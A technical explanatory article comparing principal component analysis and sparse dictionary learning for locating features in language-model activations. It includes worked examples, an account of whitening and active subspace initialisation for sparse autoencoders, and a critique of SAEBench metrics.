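# Principal component analysis and dictionary learning for localising features in neural network activations

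## What the two methods compute and why they are combined

Principal component analysis (PCA) and dictionary learning are two statistical methods for describing a set of vectors as sums of fixed directions. PCA ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them. Dictionary learning fits a set of directions, often many more than the vectors have coordinates, so that each vector can be rebuilt from a few of them. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, apply both methods to a network's internal state, hoping that some of the directions will match properties the network represents, such as whether a passage is in French or whether a bracket is still open. The two methods extract different information from the same data, and researchers disagree about whether to use one or both, and in what order.

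### Activations, features and superposition

Each layer of a neural network produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or part of a word) or, in a vision model, for each image patch. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, researchers most often study the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with two small language models whose residual streams are 512 and 1,024 numbers long.

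A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents and may use. Single coordinates of an activation make poor candidates for features, because one coordinate often responds to several unrelated properties. Most work therefore starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which gives each feature a direction of its own. In the version that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt for their survey of the field, an activation $x$ is approximately a weighted sum,

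$$x \approx \sum_j f_j w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $f_j$ is how strongly that feature is present in the input. This is an assumption, and probably not a universal truth: some language models seem to arrange days and months around a circle, which takes a plane and not a line.

If every feature had a direction perpendicular to all the others, a layer with 512 coordinates could hold at most 512 features. Superposition represents more features than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions, so reading along one direction also picks up part of whatever lies along its neighbours. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. Each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, and the network stores $x = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder can treat a positive value as the first feature and a negative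 value as the second. It errs only when both are present and cancel, which happens with probability $p^2$. For $p = 0.1$ this decoder accounts for about 89 per cent of each feature's variance, rising towards 100 per cent as the features get rarer. The best linear decoder accounts for half, however rare they are. Superposition therefore works when features are sparse (mostly absent) and are read nonlinearly, and both conditions reappear in the design of dictionary learning.

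Localising a feature means finding the layer, the token position and the direction or subspace in which the network represents it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from weakest to strongest. The first is that the activation carries some statistical information about the feature. The next three are that a stated kind of decoder can read the feature accurately, that an analyst has recovered the direction itself, and that the network still behaves normally when a reconstruction replaces the activation. The fifth is that changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the sixth is that the account correctly predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to. PCA and dictionary learning both propose directions from activations alone, so an intervention is needed to find out whether the network uses those directions.

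### Principal component analysis

PCA starts from a collection of $N$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with mean $\bar{x}$. The analyst centres the data by subtracting the mean from each activation, then forms the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})^\top.$$

For any unit vector $u$, the variance of the activations along $u$ is $u^\top C u$, where $C$ is their covariance matrix. This variance is largest along the eigenvector of $C$ with the largest eigenvalue, and it equals that eigenvalue. This direction is the first principal component, PC1. PC2 is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to PC1, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The share of variance a component explains is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

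*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same directions solve a reconstruction problem. The problem is to approximate each centred data point $x$ using only $r$ perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $U$. The best approximation within their span is the projection $UU^\top x$, and the average squared error $\|x - UU^\top x\|^2$ is smallest when the columns of $U$ span the same space as the top $r$ eigenvectors. The textbook also interprets this projection as a two-layer neural network that encodes by multiplying by $U^\top$ and decodes by multiplying by $U$, with no nonlinearity in between.

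### Dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

Dictionary learning keeps the idea of encoding and decoding but changes the constraint. The directions need not be perpendicular and there may be more of them than dimensions. In exchange, each activation must get by with a few. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, give the classical form. For a dictionary $D$ whose columns have length at most one, the cost of a vector $x$ is

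$$\min_z \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

and the method looks for the $D$ that makes the average cost smallest. The quantity $\|z\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Penalising it drives most of them to exactly zero. The limit on column length matters, since otherwise the fit could dodge the penalty by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller.

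For network activations the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as the same mathematical template as classical sparse coding, with activations in place of images or audio. The encoder computes

$$z = \sigma(W x + b),$$

and the decoder rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat{x} = D z + c.$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent, a unit of the learned dictionary that may or may not correspond to a feature. The matching column of $D$ is its decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. In the simplest version, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. An SAE encodes each vector with one matrix multiplication and one nonlinearity, whereas Mairal and colleagues solve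 a new optimisation problem for each vector. Some SAE designers defend this restriction by arguing that a network probably couldn't use a feature that takes an iterative solver to read. The argument is reasonable, but Shi and colleagues note in their survey that its proponents did not test it.

Mairal and colleagues point out that no formula links the L1 penalty's $\lambda$ to the number of nonzero coefficients, so a researcher who wants about 50 active latents has to search for the right value. The penalty also biases the magnitudes downward, because it falls whenever an active latent shrinks, even if the same latents stay active. The TopK rule avoids both problems by keeping the $k$ largest latents for each activation and setting the rest to zero. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses a typical configuration, with four times as many latents as dimensions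 and $k = 64$.

Researchers usually score the result by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU),

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}.$$

A fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the mean. For PCA, FVU equals one minus the share of variance that the retained components explain. FVU weights relative errors by variance, so a large relative error along a direction with little variance barely changes it.

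When the eigenvalues are all different, the data determine every PCA component up to its sign. Dictionary learning, however, can produce different dictionaries from different random starting points, because the problem is convex in either the directions or the coefficients when the other is fixed, but not in both together.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose activations have two coordinates and contain two features, whose directions are the unit vectors $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, about 53 degrees apart. Each feature is present with probability 0.1, independently of the other, and always with strength 1. Then 81 per cent of activations are zero, 9 per cent equal $w_1$, 9 per cent equal $w_2$, and 1 per cent equal the sum $(1.6, 0.8)$.

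A quantity that is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0 has variance $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. Because the features are independent, their contributions to the covariance add:

$$C = 0.09\,(w_1 w_1^\top + w_2 w_2^\top) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1224 & 0.0432 \\ 0.0432 & 0.0576 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors are the normalised sum and difference of the two feature directions. PC1 is about $(0.894, 0.447)$, with variance 0.144, and PC2 is about $(0.447, -0.894)$, with variance 0.036. They explain 80 and 20 per cent of the variance respectively, so together they reconstruct the activations fully. But neither matches a feature direction, and PC1 lies exactly halfway between the two features. An activation with only one feature present projects onto PC1 at 0.894, whichever feature it is, and onto PC2 at 0.447 for the first feature or −0.447 for the second. Someone who inspected only PC1 would therefore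 find the same response to two unrelated properties, and might well label it as a vague mixture of both.

An activation with one feature present needs one coefficient, equal to 1, when written in the feature directions. In the principal components it needs two, with absolute values summing to about 1.34. Averaged over all activations, with the biases at zero, the L1 norm of the coefficients is 0.200 for the features and about 0.259 for the principal components. Among dictionaries with two unit-length directions and nonnegative coefficients that reconstruct every activation exactly, the true feature directions have the lowest average L1 norm. This is because the nonnegative weights needed to build a unit-length vector from unit-length directions must sum to at least 1, and they sum to exactly 1 only if one of the directions is already that vector.

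A sparse dictionary can therefore find both features, but even in this example it may not. If a third latent points along the sum of the two feature directions and takes over the 1 per cent of cases in which both features are present, the L1 norm drops slightly, to about 0.198. The penalty is then lower with a latent for the co-occurrence, which is not a separate feature in the data. TopK with two latents and $k = 2$ imposes no constraint, so many pairs of directions reconstruct the activations perfectly. With $k = 1$, the true directions leave an FVU of 3.6 per cent, all of it from activations with both features present. Tilting one direction by about seven degrees towards the other reduces this to 2.7 per cent, so the optimum is close to the true directions but does not match them exactly.

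### Why PCA misses the individual directions

The example is small but the reasons behind it are general. PCA's reconstruction error depends on $U$ only through the product $UU^\top$. Let $Q$ be any rotation of the $r$ retained coordinates, and replace $U$ by $UQ$. Then

$$(UQ)(UQ)^\top = U Q Q^\top U^\top = UU^\top,$$

and the error is exactly what it was. Every set of perpendicular axes within the chosen subspace reconstructs equally well, so reconstruction can pick out the subspace but not the axes inside it. What singles out PC1 and PC2 is the extra rule that ranks directions by variance, and nothing ties that rule to how the network divides up its inputs. The sparse model is different, as Buchanan and colleagues explain. Rotating the dictionary means rotating the coefficients the other way to compensate, and this generally turns a list with a few nonzero entries into one with many.

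PCA depends on the data only through the mean and the covariance. A Gaussian cloud with variances 0.144 and 0.036 along the same two axes would therefore yield the same components as the example, even though it contains no distinct features. The covariance does not capture sparsity, which is a property of the distribution's shape.

Orthogonality would be an obstacle even without this freedom. Principal components are at right angles by construction, so no rotation of them could match both feature directions in the example, which are not at right angles.

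PCA also returns at most $d$ components in $d$ dimensions, while a network with superposition has more than $d$ features. For example, if independent and equally frequent features lie along three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity. Every direction then has the same variance, so PCA cannot single out the feature directions, and it could return only two components in any case. A dictionary with three latents can represent all three features, and Shi and colleagues show that a simple ReLU decoder recovers them without error when only one is present at a time. If all three are present equally, they sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no features present.

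A larger dictionary supplies enough candidate directions, and the objective favours sparse descriptions, but whether those directions are the network's features depends on further assumptions. Shi and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Cui and colleagues in which the optimal SAE recovers the true features only under stringent conditions on how sparse they are.

### Where the comparison began: image coding

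The contrast between the two methods predates its use on language models. In the 1990s, several researchers tried to explain simple cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular place and angle, as the product of learning rules that amount to PCA. Olshausen and Field (1996) calculated the principal components of 8×8-pixel patches from natural scenes and found that they did not resemble the cells. The components spread over the whole patch. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, a letter to *Nature* the same year, they trained an algorithm to describe natural images with few active elements. The elements it learned were confined to small regions and tuned to an orientation and a spatial scale, much like the cells. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), studied dictionaries with more elements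 than the image has dimensions, the case that now matters for superposition.

Mairal and colleagues later compared the methods on the same data. They used two sets of face photographs and 100,000 natural image patches of 16×16 pixels, and tuned the dictionary so that each image had about ten nonzero coefficients. They also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, in which neither the directions nor the coefficients can contain negative numbers. PCA gave directions spread across the image on every data set. Non-negative factorisation gave localised parts on the faces but not on the natural patches. Dictionary learning gave localised elements on the natural patches as well.

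The comparison was qualitative, based on looking at pictures of the learned elements. In the experiments just before it, Mairal and colleagues fitted only 64 elements to these patches, which have 256 pixels each. If they kept that setting, the dictionary had fewer elements than the patches had dimensions, so the localisation came from sparsity rather than from extra elements.

Features learned from images could also be checked by eye, since an edge detector is recognisably a sensible piece of a picture, and compared with cells that neuroscientists had already measured. Features learned from a residual stream can't be checked this way, so researchers have had to add more steps to dictionary learning.

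### The stages of a pipeline

Cunningham and colleagues describe their method in three steps: sampling activations, training an autoencoder on them, and interpreting what it learned. Later work has added steps before and after training, and it helps to divide the full process into seven steps.

1. Collect. Researchers run the network on a body of text or images and save the activations at one or more layers. Delisle and Tan, for instance, mostly use 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text and the output of the middle layer. The choice limits everything after it, since a dictionary fitted at one layer describes only what the network represents there.
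2. Centre. They subtract the mean activation. The aim, according to *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), is for the latents to capture variation around the average and not an offset that all examples share. PCA needs this step in any case.
3. Transform. They may change the coordinates before training. PCA can enter here, to discard directions with little variance, to remove a dominant one, or to whiten the data, which means rotating and rescaling them until the covariance is the identity matrix.
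4. Learn. They fit the dictionary, choosing its width and its sparsity rule. Part of it may go to waste on dead latents, which never become active over a long run of data. In very wide dictionaries trained without countermeasures, Shi and colleagues report, up to 90 per cent of latents can end this way. PCA or a related method can also take the dictionary's place at this stage.
5. Group. They collect latents that seem to belong together, for example because their decoder directions are close. PCA can enter again, applied to what one group of latents reconstructs, to see how many dimensions the group really occupies.
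6. Select. They pick out the latents or groups that bear on the question at hand. Many rank latents by ablation, removing one at a time and measuring the change in the network's output. Principal components arrive already ranked, by variance, though a high rank there says little about relevance to a given task.
7. Test. They check the selected directions against labelled concepts or by intervening on the network. Here principal components can serve as a rival set of directions for the latents to beat.

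Researchers disagree about which of these roles PCA should fill, if any. Delisle and Tan, among others, would use it to prepare the data, since a few directions with enormous variance can otherwise dominate both the training of a dictionary and its scores. Others would train the dictionary first and then use PCA to describe groups of latents, because they think some features occupy a plane or a larger subspace, which a dictionary of single directions splits up. A third group doubts that the large dictionary is necessary and uses other statistics, such as the independence of components or the structure of small neighbourhoods in the data, to find useful directions with far fewer parts. The most sceptical view is that neither variance nor sparsity identifies what a network computes, because both describe the activations rather than what later layers do with them.

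## Preparing activations by whitening or by finding their active subspace

PCA can do part of the work of dictionary learning exactly, which is the argument for applying it first. An SAE's result depends on its random initialisation, whereas a single eigendecomposition of the covariance gives the activations' variance in every direction. Uneven variance makes a dictionary harder to train because strong directions dominate the training signal, and latents that start out pointing along very weak directions may never become active. If PCA can correct for this beforehand, the dictionary only has to find the sparse directions, which the covariance does not determine.

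Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. Active subspace initialisation instead starts the latents in the directions that account for most of the variance, without changing the activations.

### How whitening works

Whitening was already a standard step in sparse coding of images, and independent component analysis, a related method, also begins with it. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, applied it to SAEs. Before training, they collect activations at the chosen layer and compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $C$, as in PCA. They then decompose this matrix as $C = E \Lambda E^\top$, where the columns of $E$ are the principal components and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds their variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$. The whitening matrix is

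$$M = (\Lambda + \varepsilon I)^{-1/2} E^\top.$$

Multiplying a centred activation by $E^\top$ gives its coordinates along the principal components. The other factor divides coordinate $i$ by $\sqrt{\lambda_i + \varepsilon}$, which is nearly its standard deviation. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by a number close to zero. The covariance of $y = M(x - \mu)$ is then close to the identity matrix.

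The SAE takes $y$ as its input and produces a reconstruction $\hat{y}$, with the sparsity penalty also computed in whitened space. The last step undoes the transform,

$$\hat{x} = E\Lambda^{1/2}\hat{y} + \mu,$$

and training compares $\hat{x}$ with the original activation $x$. The mean and the whitening matrix stay fixed throughout. The order of these steps matters. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the squared error works out as

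$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2,$$

so an error along a strong component still costs more than an error of the same whitened size along a weak one. Whitening equalises what the encoder receives, but the reconstruction loss still weights each direction by its variance.

### The two-feature example after whitening

In the earlier example of two features about 53 degrees apart, PC1 and PC2 have standard deviations of 0.379 and 0.190. The first feature direction has coordinates 0.894 and 0.447 along them, and dividing by the standard deviations gives (2.36, 2.36). The second has coordinates 0.894 and −0.447, which become (2.36, −2.36). The two directions are now perpendicular and equally long, so an analyst only has to find a rotation, here 45 degrees from the principal axes, instead of searching for each direction separately.

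Whitened data have the same variance in every direction, so their covariance cannot determine that rotation. Sparsity can determine it, because when one feature is present, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to only 3.33 along the feature directions, compared with 4.71 along the principal axes.

A short calculation shows why the directions came out perpendicular. Suppose the features are independent, feature $j$ has direction $w_j$ and variance $s_j$, and nothing else contributes to the activations. Then $C = \sum_j s_j w_j w_j^\top$. Define $m_j = \sqrt{s_j}\, M w_j$, the whitened direction scaled by the feature's standard deviation. Whitening turns $C$ into the identity, so

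$$\sum_j m_j m_j^\top = M C M^\top = I.$$

If there are exactly as many features as dimensions, this equation forces the $m_j$ to be perpendicular unit vectors. With more features than dimensions, they can't all be perpendicular. The equation then only requires that the squared lengths of the $m_j$ add up to the number of dimensions and that the vectors together cover all dimensions evenly, so individual pairs can still overlap. For example, the covariance of the three directions at 120 degrees in a plane is already a multiple of the identity, so whitening changes their scale but not the angles between them.

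Whitening also fails to make feature directions orthogonal when the features are correlated. If two features in two dimensions have correlation $\rho$, the cosine of the angle between their whitened directions is $-\rho$, so a correlation of 0.5 puts them 120 degrees apart. Under superposition, whitening does not reduce dictionary learning to finding a rotation, so the argument for whitening has to be that it makes training easier.

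Sarawatula and Klindt support that argument with a simulation. They mixed two sparse sources through a random 2×2 matrix, then scored all 1,048,576 pairs of directions on a grid of angles for how sparse the coefficients were and how closely the directions matched the true ones. The sparsest pairs were largely the most accurate ones with whitening, but not without it. This is probably because the sources are often small without being exactly zero, so the overall shape of the data affects which directions look sparse, and whitening removes that effect. But the simulation has two sources in two dimensions, where the equation above already guarantees perpendicular directions. It therefore provides little evidence about superposition, and that evidence has to come from real activations.

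### The experiment and its metrics

Sarawatula and Klindt trained SAEs on a middle layer of two small language models, Pythia-160M (layer 8, 768 dimensions) and Gemma-2-2B (layer 12, 2,304 dimensions). They used dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents, with three strengths of the L1 penalty for ReLU SAEs and $k$ set to 80 or 160 for TopK SAEs. For each combination of settings, they trained one SAE with whitening and one without, which gave twelve ReLU pairs and eight TopK pairs. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens.

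They scored the results with *SAEBench*, a standard benchmark that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built because good reconstruction did not reliably predict usefulness. The whitening experiment uses five of its measures.

Loss recovered tests whether the language model still predicts text well when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. With $H_{\text{orig}}$ for the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ for the loss with the reconstruction and $H_0$ for the loss with the activation set to zero, the score is

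$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

so 1 means no damage and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than a vector of zeros. Explained variance is one minus the FVU.

Sparse probing starts from a labelled concept, such as whether a text is in French. The benchmark finds the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, fits a simple classifier to that latent alone and reports its accuracy on new examples. It averages this accuracy over 35 yes-or-no tasks, which cover professions, product categories, sentiment, languages, programming languages and news topics, according to *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026). For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B by probing the coordinates of the residual stream directly.

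Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on deliberately biased data. The data might pair one profession only with men and another only with women, so that the classifier can predict profession from gender. The benchmark then zeroes the 20 latents most associated with gender and measures what fraction of the accuracy lost to the bias is recovered, with a score of 1 meaning all of it.

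Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier per class, for instance one per profession. It zeroes the 20 latents most relevant to one class. The score is the drop in that class's accuracy minus the average drop for the other classes, so a high score means different classes depend on different latents. Both SCR and TPP measure the intervention's effect on a classifier that reads the SAE's output, not on the language model's own behaviour.

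### Results

Averaged over both models and all settings, the scores were:

| Metric | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing (1 latent) | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR (20 latents) | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP (20 latents) | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

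Every change for the ReLU SAEs is statistically significant. For TopK, sparse probing improves by about as much as it does for ReLU, but the changes in SCR and TPP are not statistically significant (p-values of 0.23 and 0.24). Reconstruction gets worse for both. Sarawatula and Klindt call the losses minor, and they are small as percentages of the original scores. But the share of the prediction loss that the reconstruction fails to recover more than doubles, from 2.0 to 4.6 per cent for ReLU and from 1.0 to 3.2 per cent for TopK.

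They conclude that researchers should consider whitening by default when interpretability matters more than reconstruction. That may be right for sparse probing, but the ReLU gains on the other two metrics are harder to interpret.

The paper's largest reported gain, a 372 per cent improvement in TPP for ReLU SAEs, starts from a very low baseline. Before whitening, removing a class's 20 latents reduced the accuracy of that class's classifier by 2.1 percentage points more than it reduced the accuracy of the others. After whitening, the gap was 9.8 points. This is a real improvement, but switching from ReLU to TopK SAEs without whitening would have raised the score further, to 14.1.

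Differences in sparsity may also confound the ReLU comparison. Whitening changes the units in which the latents are measured, so the same penalty strength may not produce the same number of active latents. Sarawatula and Klindt kept the penalty strengths fixed and do not report how many latents were active in each ReLU pair. Karvonen and colleagues found that many of the benchmark's scores depend strongly on this number, and that TPP in particular favours SAEs with more active latents, so they advise comparing methods across a range of sparsity levels. The SCR and TPP gains disappear in the TopK experiments, where $k$ fixes the sparsity. Sarawatula and Klindt attribute the difference between the ReLU and TopK results to TopK activating the same number of latents however complex the input is, but a change in sparsity within the ReLU pairs would explain it equally well.

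### How far to trust the metrics

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so any variation came from the benchmark. On an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the TPP score with 20 latents averaged 0.045 with a standard deviation of 0.016, or 36 per cent of the score. By Chanin's formula, two single scores would have to differ by about 0.063 for the difference to be meaningful. The average gain of 0.078 over twelve pairs exceeds that threshold, so noise alone is unlikely to explain it.

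More seriously, TPP may not measure quality at all. Chanin trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known features and checked whether better SAEs scored higher. With ten latents removed, TPP was essentially uncorrelated with how well the SAE had recovered the true directions (−0.03). SCR's correlation was higher at that setting (0.65), but a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones, and its correlation turned negative with 50 or more latents removed. On real activations, TPP scores with 50 or more latents removed got worse the longer an SAE trained. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

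Sparse probing did better, with a correlation of 0.70 when the concept was a single known feature and the probe used one latent. It is also the only interpretability score that improved for both kinds of SAE, so it is the best evidence for whitening. However, it depends only on when latents are active, and not on their decoder directions, which matter for localisation. In another test, Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions, so that each latent kept its activations but pointed in another latent's direction. The score for sparse probing with five latents fell only from 0.858 to 0.857. The whitening results therefore suggest that the latents become active in closer agreement with human labels, but they can't show that the decoder directions are any closer to the network's features.

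Half of the experiment used Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues found that the metrics based on labelled concepts behave differently on this model. They think it is too small to represent concepts such as professions robustly, and they focused on Gemma-2-2B instead. Averaging over the two models hides any such difference in the effect of whitening.

### Estimation error and amplified noise

Whitening needs the whole covariance matrix, including its smallest eigenvalues, and Sarawatula and Klindt estimated it from only 20,480 activations for Pythia-160M and 32,768 for Gemma-2-2B. For Gemma this is about 14 activations per dimension. With that many independent samples, the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory implies that the standard deviation of the whitened data would range from about 0.8 to about 1.35 across directions, when it should be 1 in all of them. Tokens from the same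 document tend to have similar activations, so the samples are not independent and the true error is probably larger. A bigger sample would reduce the error and add little compute, since the SAEs are then trained on 500 million tokens.

The other risk is that whitening amplifies noise, which would happen even with a perfect estimate. Suppose the two-feature example had a third coordinate containing only noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Whitening would multiply PC1 by 2.6, PC2 by 5.3 and the noise by 100, so the noise would account for a third of the encoder's input variance. Only $\varepsilon$ limits this amplification, and it has little effect along directions whose variance is much larger than $\varepsilon$.

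Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that this may explain the worse reconstruction, because an SAE that treats all directions as equally important will use some of its capacity on noise. Their loss function partly prevents this. It compares activations in the original units, where an error of that size along the noise direction adds little to the loss, so training does little to make the SAE reconstruct the noise. But the noise can still do harm through the encoder, because a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest latents and whitening enlarges the latents that respond to weak directions. Sarawatula and Klindt propose combining whitening with a denoising step in future work.

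How much whitening helps or harms also depends on how uneven the variance was beforehand. On Qwen-2.5-7B, where almost all the variance lies along PC1, Delisle and Tan found that whitening reduced the error outside PC1 by 39.4 per cent, compared with 37.6 per cent from removing PC1 alone. But whitening also raised the total error to 2.4 times its usual value.

### Effective rank and the active subspace

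Active subspace initialisation addresses the problem of dead latents. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) count a latent as dead if it never activates over 10 million tokens. They found that SAEs trained on one kind of activation had far more dead latents than SAEs trained on other kinds, and traced the difference to how many dimensions the activations actually use.

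Their measure is the effective rank. They put the centred activations into a matrix with one row per token and compute its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, which are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal components. Dividing each by their sum gives a set of proportions,

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j},$$

and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these proportions,

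$$\operatorname{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

Three equal singular values give an effective rank of 3, and a single nonzero singular value gives 1. Singular values of 2, 1 and 1 give proportions of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and an effective rank of 2.83. Using variances instead of standard deviations would give weak directions less weight and lower the effective rank of the same data to 2.38.

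In a transformer layer, attention moves information between tokens, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately, and both write to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues collected 10 million activations each from the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of several language models. The effective rank of the attention output was typically about 60 per cent of the number of dimensions, against about 90 per cent for the other two. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the top 39.1 per cent of the attention output's components were enough to recover 99 per cent of the prediction loss, compared with 96.9 per cent for the residual stream.

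Much of the reduction comes from the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads. Each head writes to its own small subspace, and these subspaces overlap, so together they cover fewer dimensions than they could.

Wang and colleagues' appendix contains exceptions to the pattern they call universal. In Qwen3-4B, the residual stream had an effective rank of 990, below the attention output's 1,122, and Qwen3-8B showed the same reversal on code. One very large singular value could produce this result, since it would make up most of the total and leave small proportions for the others.

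### Starting the latents in the active subspace

SAEs normally start with random decoder directions spread over all dimensions. If the activations lie mostly in a subspace, the part of each direction outside it is wasted. Under the TopK rule, a latent receives a training signal from the reconstruction only if it is among the $k$ largest. A latent that starts out poorly aligned with the activations can fail to reach the top $k$ on every input, in which case it never improves.

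Wang and colleagues' remedy is to take the top $d_{\text{init}}$ right singular vectors of the centred activations, which are the leading principal components, as the columns of a matrix $V$. They generate random decoder directions as usual and project each one onto the span of those vectors:

$$d_j \leftarrow V V^\top d_j.$$

The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent initially responds to the same direction it writes. Training then proceeds normally. Most experiments used 768 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, and anything from 256 to 2,048 worked acceptably.

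For the attention output of the middle layer, with 32,768 latents and $k = 50$, ordinary TopK training left about 16,100 latents dead. The usual remedy, an auxiliary loss that encourages the SAE to use dead latents, left 55, and active subspace initialisation left 4. Active subspace initialisation also had the lowest reconstruction error, 5 per cent below ordinary training and a little under 2 per cent below the auxiliary loss. These differences in error are small but were highly significant over 15 random seeds per method. When Wang and colleagues instead started the latents in a random subspace of the same size, every measure got worse, so the benefit comes from choosing the right subspace and not from starting in a smaller one.

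In dictionaries with a million latents, the share of dead latents fell from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent, but this required both the initialisation and a different optimiser, SparseAdam. The initialisation alone still left many latents dead, more than the auxiliary loss did. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps a running average of past gradients for each parameter. This average becomes outdated when a latent is inactive for a long time, and the first update after the latent becomes active again can be badly wrong. SparseAdam updates a latent's parameters and running averages only when the latent is active. It doesn't depend on PCA and would work with any initialisation, so only part of the improvement is due to PCA.

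Effective rank doesn't fully account for dead latents either. Wang and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs with 32 active latents out of 32,768 on the residual stream at two layers of Llama-3.1-8B with almost identical effective ranks, 3,611 and 3,634. At the first layer, 45.7 per cent of latents were dead, compared with 0.26 per cent at the second. Allowing more active latents reduced the share of dead latents at the first layer to 8 per cent with 64 active and 0.1 per cent with 128. Wang and colleagues describe low rank as a key factor but acknowledge that they have not established how it causes latents to die.

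Active subspace initialisation brought very little improvement on the residual stream, where researchers most often train SAEs and where activations use nearly all of the dimensions.

### Whether the additional latents are any good

The number of dead latents is a poor measure of a dictionary's quality. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the auxiliary loss left only 98 latents dead while active subspace initialisation left 5,308, yet active subspace initialisation gave the lower reconstruction error (0.289 against 0.298). Many of the latents that the auxiliary loss keeps in use evidently contribute little.

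To check the quality of their latents, Wang and colleagues rated 50 randomly chosen latents from an SAE with active subspace initialisation and 50 from an ordinary TopK SAE, without knowing which SAE each came from. The scale ran from 1, for no recognisable pattern in the inputs that activated the latent, to 5, for a clear pattern without exceptions. With active subspace initialisation, 31 of the 50 latents scored 4 or 5, compared with 30 for the ordinary SAE. Eight latents in each group scored 1.

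The test did not isolate the latents that would otherwise have been dead, and it is not obvious how a test could, since the latents of two separately trained SAEs do not correspond one to one. The evidence about them is therefore indirect. With the default settings, the new initialisation roughly doubles the number of live latents, so if the additional ones were meaningless, about half of a random sample should have scored 1. Only 16 per cent did. Quality may still have declined moderately, because with 50 latents per group the test could easily miss a difference of less than about 19 percentage points. The ratings also cover only what activates a latent, not whether the language model uses its direction.

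### Starting in a subspace and discarding the rest

An analyst could also use PCA to reduce dimensions more drastically, by keeping only the top components and training the dictionary on those. The dictionary could not then recover any part of a feature's direction that lies outside the retained components. This might do little harm for the attention output, where 39.1 per cent of the components recover 99 per cent of the loss. The risk would be much bigger for the residual stream, and even a component that barely affects the average loss could matter for some rare behaviour.

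Active subspace initialisation keeps the full activations. In the SAE's squared-error loss, the update to a decoder direction is proportional to the reconstruction error, which includes whatever lies outside the initial subspace, so a latent can start moving out of the subspace at the first training step. Wang and colleagues checked whether the initialisation made the SAE neglect the weak directions. The reconstruction error in those directions was slightly lower than with ordinary training (0.00334 against 0.00350), but no live latent in either SAE had a cosine similarity above 0.15 with them. The signal there may be too small for an SAE to learn from, which would be a reason to whiten, since whitening makes weak signals larger. Or those directions may contain only minor parts of features that lie mostly elsewhere, in which case whitening would mostly amplify noise. The experiment can't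 distinguish between these explanations.

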